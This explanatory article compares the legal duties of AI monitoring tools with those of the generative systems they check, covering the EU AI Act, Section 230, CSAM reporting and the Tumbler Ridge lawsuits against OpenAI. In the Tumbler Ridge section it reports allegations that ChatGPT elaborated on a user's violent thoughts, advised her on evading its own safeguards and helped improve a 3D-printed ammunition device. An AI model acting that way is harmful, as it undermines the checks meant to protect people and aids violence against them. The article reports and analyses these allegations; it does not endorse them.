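# When monitoring tools face heavier regulation than the AI systems they monitor

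## What it means for a monitor to be regulated more heavily

Under the European Union's AI Act, software that a university buys to catch students cheating in exams is a high-risk system, the most heavily regulated class of AI that a company can legally sell. The chatbot a student might cheat with generally falls outside that class. The European Commission gives exam-monitoring software as a standard example of high risk in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

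A monitoring tool, or monitor, is software that detects, classifies, filters, tests or logs what another system or its users do. Examples include detectors of AI-written text, scanners for illegal images, and the safety filters that AI companies add to their own models. Many monitors are classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories such as "abusive" or "not abusive". A generative system is an AI system that produces text, images, audio, video or code. A regulatory asymmetry exists when the law puts more duties or more legal risk on the monitor than on the system it checks.

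Critics of such asymmetries argue that somebody has to catch the misuse of generative systems, and that every duty on a tool that does this makes it more expensive to build or riskier to buy. Defenders respond that monitoring usually involves reading things people thought were private or accusing somebody, and that it is sometimes wrong. Both points can hold for the same tool, so the reason for each rule matters as much as how strict it is.

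### Four triggers

Few laws mention monitors specifically. A law applies to a monitor because of what the monitor does, what it reads, what its owner learns from it, or what its seller promises.

The software in the exam example is regulated more heavily because it is used on people, and a flag from it can put a student in front of a disciplinary panel. The worry is a false positive, when the monitor flags a case although nothing is wrong. In its questions and answers on the AI Act, the European Commission warns that even a 0.1% error rate matters when police run face recognition on large crowds, for example at train stations. If 100,000 people pass through a station in a day and five of them are on a wanted list, a system that finds all five but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will raise about 105 alerts, about 100 of them for the wrong person.

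This trigger depends on the monitor's code and on whose behalf it is used. An accounting firm that runs a money-laundering detector because the law requires it to is acting on its own behalf, so the European Commission would keep that detector out of the high-risk category for law enforcement. If the police delegated the same search to the firm, the detector could fall into that category.

A monitor can also face heavier regulation because of the data it uses. Testing whether a system treats ethnic groups differently usually requires knowing who belongs to which group, and EU law closely protects that information. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets a chatbot's maker process such data to look for bias only where this is strictly necessary and under a list of safeguards. These conditions don't affect a maker that doesn't run the test.

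A monitor can also add to a firm's legal exposure, because liability often depends on what the firm knew. Since 2 December 2026 the amended Act has banned the sale of image generators that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards to prevent this and to "correct observed or reported misuse". A provider with a good abuse detector observes more misuse and so has more to correct. However, the amendment's preamble lists abuse detection among the safeguards a provider might use, so a provider who refuses to look for misuse could be found to lack adequate safeguards.

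The last trigger is the seller's claim of accuracy. Companies market detectors on their accuracy, while a chatbot's maker seldom promises any single rate of correct answers. Under US advertising law, a company that advertises its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate needs evidence for that figure. The EU's AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, and the European Commission looks for that purpose in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A sentence on a sales page can therefore help move a tool into the high-risk class.

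Other AI systems can also set off each of these triggers. A chatbot that an employer uses to rank job applicants evaluates people too, and it can be classed as high-risk for that reason. But monitors are more likely to set off several triggers at once. For example, a scanner that searches private messages for crimes handles sensitive data, flags users as suspected offenders and alerts its owner to the offence.

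### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of the rules for a monitor and a generator uses the same jurisdiction, the same activity (such as one exam or one bank transfer), and the same date. Without a shared jurisdiction, it is easy to produce an asymmetry by picking the strictest rule for the monitor from one country and the loosest rule for the generator from another. The date matters because much of this law has changed since 2024 and some of it does not yet apply.

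With those two held constant, there are three things to compare. The first is the duties, including whether a firm must meet them before it sells anything or only after something goes wrong. The second is the penalties, which include private lawsuits and criminal charges as well as fines. The third is who bears the duties and penalties. The AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A duty on a university that deploys a detector costs the detector's maker nothing directly, though the maker may well lose a customer because of it.

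Sometimes the comparison finds no asymmetry, or finds one that runs the other way. The AI Act has examples of both.

### The EU AI Act in outline

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025). A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, as the large language models behind chatbots do. The chatbot itself is a system. One company can therefore have separate duties for the model and the system.

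The EU's AI Act sorts systems into four classes. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices in the top class, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems come next, followed by systems with transparency duties, which cover most chatbots and deepfake generators. The Act places almost no duties on the remaining systems.

A system can become high-risk by two routes. The first covers a system that is a product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside check before sale. The second covers a system whose intended purpose matches an entry in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas that include education, employment, law enforcement and migration. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission reviewed that list in May 2026 and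 saw no need for immediate changes. The draft guidelines treat intended purpose as the only test for the Annex III route, so putting a human in charge of the final decision does not take a system off the list.

There is one way out. A provider may exempt a listed system, on its own assessment, if the system

- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves work that a person has already finished,
- checks completed decisions against earlier patterns, without replacing them unless a person properly reviews the case, or
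- does preparatory work for somebody else's assessment.

The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things like their behaviour or reliability. This excludes many monitors, because their purpose is to evaluate somebody's behaviour. A tool that sorts school applications by the grade applied for, by contrast, can use the exemption to leave the high-risk class.

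If a system stays in the class, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment before sale, a check that it meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider must also run a quality management system, register the product in a public EU database and report serious incidents. Deployers have to follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system and tell people when it helps make decisions about them.

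Providers of general-purpose models have different duties. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, keep a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of a model with "systemic risk" must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model and the machines it runs on. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

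Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. The amendment of 8 July 2026 therefore moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (those on the Annex III list) and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one of the expected harmonised standards.

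The table lists these dates beside those for generative systems, also from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The fines are maximums, and for larger companies the maximum is whichever figure is higher.

| Rules | Who mainly bears them | Apply from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Model providers | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
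| Marking of AI-generated content | Providers of generative systems | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | €15 million or 3% |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Providers of generative systems, and users who seek such output | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Providers and deployers, including those of some monitors | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
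| High-risk systems in regulated products | Providers and deployers, including those of some monitors | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

High-risk systems already on the market by the 2027 date are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An exam monitor sold to private colleges in 2027, before the duties apply, could stay exempt for years if its design doesn't change significantly.

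### Why counting rules misleads

As of early December 2026, the EU rules in the first three rows of the table are in force and apply to generative systems. The heavy high-risk duties in the last two rows, which cover monitors, do not apply yet. A count of the articles for a high-risk monitor against the few transparency duties on a chatbot would show a large asymmetry, but it would badly misstate the current EU position because it includes duties that are not yet in force. Some monitors do already face AI Act rules (an exam tool that infers emotions from students' faces has been unlawful since February 2025), and data protection law applies to all monitors that handle personal data.

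The Commission has also begun to apply the model rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. No maker of exam software has yet been held responsible for breaching a high-risk duty, because those duties do not yet apply.

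The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* and *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* list the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for providers of high-risk systems and makers of general-purpose models. Small and medium-sized firms get the lower of the two figures, so a detector company with €10 million in yearly sales could pay at most €300,000. A model maker with sales of €20 billion gets the higher figure and could pay up to €600 million. Both fines are 3% of sales, but the cost of preparing the paperwork does not fall in proportion to a company's size.

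A count also assumes that monitors and generators are separate products, but often they are not. A chatbot may include its own abuse classifier, and a school could instruct the same chatbot to monitor an exam. If the chatbot was not already high-risk, the school may take on a provider's duties under the Act because it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose. The European Commission would also treat an entire general-purpose system as high-risk if the company behind it presented it as fit for almost anything and did not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's examples or advertising promoted them.

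This is why the chatbot in the opening example is only "generally" outside the class. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means. If the courts accept the Commission's reading, many chatbots could fall into the same class as the exam monitor. Their makers might then face two sets of fines, because the law firm CMS interprets the penalties for general-purpose models as additional to those for high-risk systems.

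Companies cannot easily avoid regulation by splitting a product into parts. If several components together influence a decision about a person, the European Commission would assess them as a single system, even if one of them could have claimed an exemption alone. A monitor built into a larger AI product may therefore have to be classified together with the whole product.

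## Liability for services that monitor and so know

Companies faced legal risk from what they learned by monitoring their services long before generative AI. Two New York libel cases from the 1990s showed that the law could leave a company worse off for checking its service for abuse than for ignoring it.

### CompuServe and Prodigy

CompuServe sold subscribers access to databases and discussion forums, one of which carried Rumorville USA, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism. The owners of a competing gossip service sued CompuServe over statements about them in the newsletter. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge ruled for CompuServe without a trial. One outside firm ran the forum and another wrote the newsletter, which reached subscribers as soon as it was uploaded, so CompuServe had no chance to read it first. The judge compared CompuServe to a bookshop or a library.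 Under libel law, such businesses are distributors, which are liable only if they knew or had reason to know of the libel.

Prodigy, a competitor, sold itself as the family-friendly service. It published content rules, ran software that screened posts for offensive language, and let its discussion leaders delete posts. In October 1994 an anonymous user accused a brokerage, Stratton Oakmont, of fraud in a share offering. The brokerage sued, and in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) a state trial judge held that Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, and therefore liable for the post even if nobody at the company had known about it. Prodigy objected that its users posted about 60,000 messages a day, too many for staff to read. The judge replied that Prodigy had chosen to control content for commercial reasons and had to accept more liability than a service that did not. The two sides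 settled, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

Suppose two services each carry 60,000 posts a day, of which 60 are libellous. The first doesn't look at any of them, so it is a distributor and isn't liable for the libels until somebody complains. The second runs a filter that catches 54 of them. Filtering makes it a publisher, so it is liable for the six that got through, even though its users see a tenth as much libel. A better filter helps only a little, because a service that misses one libel a day still has more liability than the one that doesn't look. The second service could get rid of the risk by approving every post in advance, which it can't afford, or by switching the filter off.

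Prodigy's software screened for bad language, but the company became liable for libel, which the software was never designed to find.

### What section 230 changed

Congress responded within a year with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), which has two main protections. The first bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. The second protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable, and it also covers companies that give others the technical means to filter. The congressional report on the bill named the Prodigy decision as one the section was meant to overrule.

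In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that section 230 protected America Online even after Zeran had repeatedly told the company that somebody was posting offensive advertisements with his phone number. The judges reasoned that if a complaint could create liability, services would delete anything that anybody complained about and avoid looking for problems themselves. For most claims about users' posts, a US service therefore doesn't increase its liability by monitoring posts or learning that they are harmful. This leaves people like Zeran with no claim against a company that knew about the harm and left the posts up.

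Section 230 also helps companies that only make monitoring tools. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a federal appeals court threw out an advertising software company's suit against a security firm whose product had blocked its programs. Ten years later, in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes*, the same court refused immunity to a firm that had allegedly blocked programs to hurt a competitor.

The makers of generative systems probably get less protection. The first part of section 230 covers only information from "another" provider, and the statute counts anyone even partly responsible for creating information as its provider. A chatbot's maker seems to fit that description when the chatbot writes something new. The section's two sponsors, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, have said they did not mean it to cover generative AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a Supreme Court hearing in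 2023. But a chatbot that repeats a passage from a website is somewhat like a search engine, which section 230 does protect, and the user's prompt may supply much of what is objectionable in an answer. Courts may well treat quoted text differently from new text.

A company has better legal protection for filtering its chatbot than for what the chatbot says. If it blocks a prompt or bans a user in good faith, the second protection should usually cover it. That protection doesn't extend to harmful answers that the filter misses. But if those answers count as the company's own speech, the company was already responsible for them, so adding a filter doesn't worsen its legal position the way moderating posts worsened Prodigy's.

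A company can still be liable for what it learns about its users. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman sued the owner of a networking site for models, alleging that the company knew two men were using the site to find victims and had failed to warn her. The federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states held that section 230 did not bar the claim, because the company could have posted a warning without removing anything a user had written. The judges noted that the company had learned of the men from an outside source, so they did not have to decide what happens when the knowledge comes from a company's own monitor.

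### Child abuse material and the duty to report

Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, where the most important duty that depends on knowledge is the duty to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, an online provider that gains actual knowledge of apparent CSAM on its service must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit clearinghouse that passes reports to the police. Since 2024, a large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report has faced a fine of up to $850,000 for the first failure and up to $1 million for any later one. The statute does not require anyone to monitor users or search for CSAM.

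A provider that never looks for CSAM will have little to report. Companies have made very different choices about scanning. The clearinghouse received 267 reports from Apple for 2023 and more than 30 million from Meta's services. Those figures don't measure how much CSAM each company hosted, since their products differ and one image can produce many reports. Still, they suggest that the reporting duty has not deterred every large company from scanning. A separate provision helps by shielding providers from most lawsuits over their reports.

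Congress could close the gap by ordering every provider to scan, but the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the government, makes that risky. The amendment doesn't bind a private company that searches its own servers for its own reasons. If the company finds CSAM and reports it, prosecutors can generally use what it found. But a company that searches under a government order may be acting as the government's agent, and a government search of private messages normally needs a warrant based on suspicion of a particular person. Scanning everyone's messages has no such basis. Defendants would ask judges to exclude the images and any evidence police found through them, so the law could weaken prosecutions.

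Case law gives this worry some support. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches, including tests that federal rules encouraged but did not require. It upheld the tests because their purpose was railway safety. That reasoning would be harder to apply to scanning whose main purpose is to find evidence of crime. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), America Online's filter had matched one of four images attached to an email, and an analyst at the clearinghouse opened all four. A federal appeals court held that opening the email was a search and that the clearinghouse was a government body or agent, partly because of its duties under federal statutes. Judges often reject defendants' arguments that providers are government agents too, noting that section 2258A lets companies decide whether to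 scan.

The US rule can't easily remove providers' incentive not to look. The reporting duty can apply only after a provider finds something, because an order to search could make the evidence inadmissible.

### The EU's answer

EU law keeps the link between knowledge and liability. Under the Digital Services Act (2022), a hosting service, one that stores material for its users, is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the content or lose that protection. This rule resembles the one for distributors in *Cubby*, and on its own could have produced the same problem as *Prodigy*.

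Article 7 is meant to prevent that. A service doesn't lose its protection just because it voluntarily looks for illegal content, provided it does so "in good faith and in a diligent manner". In the example of the two services, the one with the filter would not be liable for the six libels it missed. It could still be liable for any that it found, recognised as illegal and left up. Section 230 would protect it in both situations. Under Article 7, a service that looks for illegal content must still deal with what it finds, so a company that wants to minimise that work still has some reason to look less.

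Other parts of the Act make it harder for services to remain ignorant. Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, but users can send a hosting service notices, and a clear enough notice counts as knowledge. Very large platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, which would be hard to do without monitoring. Article 18 goes further than US law on violence by requiring a hosting service to promptly tell the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety. Whether a chatbot is a hosting service is debatable, since it stores its users' prompts but writes the answers itself.

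Article 7 also deals only with liability for content. It does not permit services to read private messages, and scanning them for CSAM has required a separate derogation from EU privacy law.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026).

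OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the plaintiffs suing the company allege that its automated system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that a safety team reviewed the conversations and recommended telling the police, and that company leaders overruled the team. OpenAI accepts that it banned the account and did not alert the police, but disputes part of the plaintiffs' version of who made the decision. Soon after the shooting, the Saskatchewan news site paNOW reported the company's explanation that the account fell below its threshold for a referral because it had seen no credible or imminent planning. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief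 executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

The monitor flagged someone who went on to kill, though that is much easier to see now than it was in June 2025. Nobody can tell from one correct flag how many similar flags concerned novelists, gamers or unhappy teenagers who never hurt anyone, and a referral threshold has to work for those people too.

Families and victims filed seven suits against OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in April 2026. Thirty more plaintiffs later brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The government of British Columbia sued on 21 September, asserting that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

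The families' suits claim both that OpenAI was negligent, because it knew about the danger and told nobody, and that ChatGPT was a defective product. One complaint alleges that the model Van Rootselaar used was built to accept and elaborate on violent thoughts when it should have challenged them. Mother Jones has since reported that the chatbot advised her on getting around its own safeguards and on improving an ammunition device she had 3D-printed, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

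In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. In filings quoted in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), the company describes the issues as ones of British Columbian law and policy. The choice of court could affect the outcome, because a Canadian court would apply its own test for when one party owes another a duty of care.

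OpenAI also argues that it had no duty to call the police. A less redacted version of its motion became public on 7 December. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, the company contends that no law required it to report the conversations and that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn. The judge had not ruled on that argument by then.

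OpenAI wanted the chat logs kept sealed, partly because of the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts what communications providers may disclose. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the logs released and found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. This finding could also matter for the duty to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) under Section 2258A, which takes its definition of a provider from the same body of law. If a court held that a chatbot falls outside that definition, the chatbot's maker might have no statutory duty to report CSAM.

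### Would OpenAI have been safer without a monitor?

Monitoring probably does increase OpenAI's exposure to the claim that it should have called the police. US negligence law doesn't usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person, even when they know about the danger, unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the dangerous person. The best-known example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person. If the Tumbler Ridge court finds no such relationship between OpenAI and its user, the flag of June 2025 creates no duty, and a company without a monitor would have been in the same position. If the court does find one, the flag becomes some of the plaintiffs' best evidence, because it shows what OpenAI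 knew and when.

In another case, a woman is suing OpenAI in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it "could not have known" what the gunman planned. That argument would be hard to make about an account that the company's staff had reviewed and banned.

Monitoring can also help create a duty where none existed. Under US negligence law, someone who volunteers to protect others may be liable for doing it carelessly, usually if the carelessness increased the danger or somebody relied on the help. In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy of notifying the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. A future plaintiff could try to use that policy against OpenAI. The argument would be close to the reasoning in *Prodigy*, in which a company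 took on responsibility by trying to keep order.

But negligence law can also hold a company liable for not looking. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm. Radio stations had broadcast a warning, but neither tug had a working receiver. Although most tug owners did not supply radios then, a federal appeals court held the owner liable because a careful owner would have done so. The crews' ignorance of the storm was no excuse, because it resulted from the owner's negligence. *Tarasoff* similarly applies to therapists who should have recognised a danger as well as those who did.

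Plaintiffs already make this argument against chatbot companies. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations but chose not to. Their complaint contrasts this with the company's readiness to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes another suicide case in which the plaintiffs list "robust crisis escalation" among the safer designs OpenAI could have used. New York has put part of the argument into a statute, which since November 2025 has required operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts.

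A company without monitoring would also have faced the defective-product claim over Tumbler Ridge, but with less evidence for its defense. OpenAI says in its motion that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help. It also says that her use of ChatGPT fell by over 90% after she complained about a new version and wrote that she would switch to other AI tools. The plaintiffs will dispute what those numbers prove, and the refusals could equally be taken as warnings to OpenAI. But OpenAI could not have produced the figures without its filters and logs.

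Switching the monitor off would therefore have exchanged one legal risk for another. A company is more likely to be tempted to keep the monitor but learn less from it. It could ban accounts automatically and never have an employee read the conversations, so that plaintiffs have no internal debate to quote. It could also delete flags quickly. Either step would weaken the claim that the company knew, but would also make anyone less likely to notice the next attacker. A company could instead report far more users, which would shift the burden to the police and to the harmless people they visit.

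### Proposals for a reporting duty

A statute could settle when a company must call the police. Tim Marple, who used to work on threat detection at OpenAI, told NPR that he favours mandatory reporting. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks Canada could pass such a law but calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable". Each AI company currently sets its own policy, she told The Canadian Press (*Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple*, 2026).

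Others object to the surveillance that a reporting duty might bring. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, has warned that simply requiring companies to monitor private conversations and report them to the police would raise serious concerns about privacy and Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. It would prefer rules on how companies design their chatbots. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, the law professor Geist (2026) opposed extending an earlier online safety bill to chatbots after reports that a minister might press companies to report more. In the US, Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University sees the lawsuits as an attempt to regulate speech and worries that strict rules would make chatbots less useful to people who need them.

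The Canadian government has so far proposed a milder rule. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, would create a Digital Safety Act and a commission to enforce it, according to the law firm Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) explains that companies would have to report their criteria and procedures for notifying the police about users who may harm others. As described there, the bill would not itself set the threshold for doing so. Unlike the duty in section 2258A, this one would apply even if a company had found nothing, so a company that had chosen not to look would presumably have to tell the regulator that.

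## Exam-cheating detectors and chatbots under the EU AI Act

The suits over Tumbler Ridge concern what a monitor had already found, but a company that sells exam-monitoring software in the EU will have duties before its product flags any student, because the AI Act regulates such software based on its intended purpose. Point 3(d) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems intended "for monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests" at schools, universities and other training institutions.

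The European Commission reads the words "during tests" as excluding much of the software that teachers use to catch students who hand in a chatbot's work.

### What counts as a test

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 limit point 3(d) to supervised assessments that count towards a grade, such as written exams, oral exams and online exams monitored by webcam. Prohibited behaviour can be anything that undermines the exam, including plagiarism and collusion, and the point covers software that checks for it either during the exam or afterwards. The Commission's examples of high-risk products include a system that combines face recognition, keystroke analysis and screen monitoring, and cameras used to detect forbidden devices in an exam hall.

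Checking homework and essays for plagiarism falls outside point 3(d), because students write that work unsupervised and the software examines it only after they hand it in.

The education part of the Commission's draft does not mention detectors of AI-written text. These tools estimate from a text's wording whether a chatbot produced it, whereas a plagiarism checker compares the text with a database of existing work. But the Commission's reasoning about plagiarism checkers applies equally to them. A detector that a university runs on term papers is probably not a high-risk system under point 3(d), but the same detector probably is if the university builds it into a supervised online exam. The classification is less clear when students type an essay in an exam hall and the detector checks it a week later. The draft covers monitoring after the event, but it requires a system to both monitor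 and detect, and a detector that checks only the finished essay arguably does not monitor the students.

Other entries in Annex III might still cover a coursework detector. Point 3(b) covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, and the Commission limits it to assessments that count toward a final grade or qualification. A detector assesses who wrote an essay rather than how good it is, so its vendor has a decent argument that point 3(b) doesn't apply. The argument is weaker if the product deducts marks automatically.

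Point 3(a) covers systems that determine admission. In 2023 an administrative court in Munich upheld a university's rejection of a master's applicant whose essay appeared to be partly AI-written. The university had relied on detection software and its professors' judgement. Software used this way could well be high-risk once the duties apply.

All of this could change. By late July 2026 the European Commission had adopted final guidelines on the Act's transparency duties but only a draft on high-risk systems, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The draft was still on the Commission's page in early December. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Commission can also amend Annex III, under articles reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. It could add coursework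 detectors if it concluded that they were as risky as the uses already listed.

### The duties side by side

The table compares the duties of three hypothetical companies from 2 December 2027: one that sells an exam monitor, one that sells a general chatbot, and one that makes the model behind the chatbot. The exam monitor company's duties begin on that date, while the other two companies' duties already apply. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers all three if they sell in the EU, wherever they are based.

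| | Vendor of an exam monitor | Provider of a general chatbot | Maker of the underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find, test for and reduce risks throughout the product's life | None | Assess and reduce systemic risks (most capable models only) |
| Data governance | Use relevant, representative data and examine it for bias | None | Copyright policy and public summary of training content |
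| Documentation | Technical file, kept for ten years, and a quality management system | None | Technical file, and information for companies that build on the model |
| Logging | Automatic record of events, kept for at least six months | None | None, but makers of the most capable models must track serious incidents |
| Human oversight | Design the product so that a person can understand, override and stop it | None | None |
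| Accuracy and security | Declare accuracy in the instructions; protect against errors and attacks | None | Security (most capable models only) |
| Conformity assessment | Required before sale | None | None |
| Registration | Entry in the EU database | None | Notify the Commission if the model reaches the threshold for systemic risk |
| Transparency | Clear instructions for schools | Tell users they are dealing with an AI; mark output as AI-generated | See documentation |
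| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% |

"None" refers only to the Act's routine duties. All three companies, including the chatbot's provider, must still comply with the Act's bans and with data protection law.

Companies such as OpenAI and Google make both the chatbot and the model, so the duties in both right-hand columns apply to them. Adding those columns together brings the totals closer, but the duties address different harms. For example, the maker of a very capable model has to assess whether it could help somebody build a biological weapon. Neither set requires anyone to measure how often the chatbot wrongly tells a teacher that a student cheated.

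Some of the vendor's duties are less demanding than they appear. For an AI system used in education, the vendor carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside auditor. The European Union's 2026 amendment also lets all small and medium-sized vendors use a simpler quality management system, which previously only the smallest firms could do.

The missing technical standards may be a bigger problem. A vendor that follows the official harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the law, but the only one available by October 2026 covers quality management, according to the European Parliament's research service. Vendors still have none for accuracy, data or human oversight, where a badly made exam monitor is most likely to hurt a student. Model makers have no harmonised standards, although they can follow a voluntary code of practice.

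Schools must also meet the basic duties of any deployer, such as following the vendor's instructions, and keep the logs they control. A public university, or a private one that provides a public service, must also assess an exam monitor's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it, and send the results to the regulator. The questionnaire for this assessment is still a draft, open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (2026).

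Under the AI Act, a student who fails an exam because of a high-risk monitor will be able to ask the university to explain what part the software played in the decision. The Act doesn't give this right to a student accused over a coursework essay if the detector isn't high-risk.

### How a monitor leaves the class and a chatbot enters it

Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that play only a minor part in a decision. The European Commission gives two examples from exams. One is software that matches a candidate to an identity document and leaves any decision to the human proctor. The other is software that a proctor consults after noticing a student who keeps looking away from the screen.

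A vendor that uses the exemption must still document why it applies before selling the product, show that assessment to regulators if they ask, and register the product in the EU database. The European Union shortened the database entry in 2026 but kept the registration requirement. The maker of a coursework plagiarism checker has none of these duties, because its product is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

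Systems that profile people can't use the exemption, as the law firm Cuatrecasas points out. The exemption rests on the idea that the system has little influence on what happens to a person. Lawmakers did not accept this for software that evaluates people, even if a human makes the final decision. Scoring each student's behaviour for signs of cheating is hard to describe as anything other than profiling, and the Commission expects AI systems used in education to profile people often.

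This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's example of the suspicious proctor. The software in that example compares a student's keystrokes and mouse movements with known patterns of cheating and reports whether they match. That looks very much like an automated evaluation of behaviour, and if it is, the exemption can't apply. The Commission does not explain the difference, so a vendor that relied on the example would be taking a risk. It would also be odd to regulate software that monitors every student more heavily than software that a proctor uses on one suspect, who has more to lose from a mistake.

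A chatbot can become high-risk if it is used for grading. The Commission treats AI that grades exams or assignments as high-risk if the grades count towards a final result, and it would include a learning assistant that writes a report on each student at the end of a unit if teachers use the reports to set grades. A chatbot that only helps students practise is not high-risk. Neither is one that students choose to use on their own, unless it leads to a recognised qualification.

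A company that starts selling its chatbot for grading or proctoring takes on all of a vendor's duties. Under Article 25 of the Act, a reseller that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk product can take on those duties too.

The two sellers may have different regulators. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models, will generally supervise a grading tool that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A national authority will usually supervise a similar tool that a small vendor builds on another company's model.

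### How often the tools are wrong

The Act's preamble justifies the high-risk label for educational AI on the ground that such systems "may determine the educational and professional course of a person's life". The strength of that argument depends partly on how often the systems make mistakes.

The evidence on how well exam monitors detect cheating is limited but not encouraging. In a 2021 experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, Bergmans and colleagues had 30 computer science students take an online test under Proctorio, a widely used exam monitor. They asked six to cheat, and Proctorio flagged none of the six. The experiment was small, and computer science students are probably better than most at evading software.

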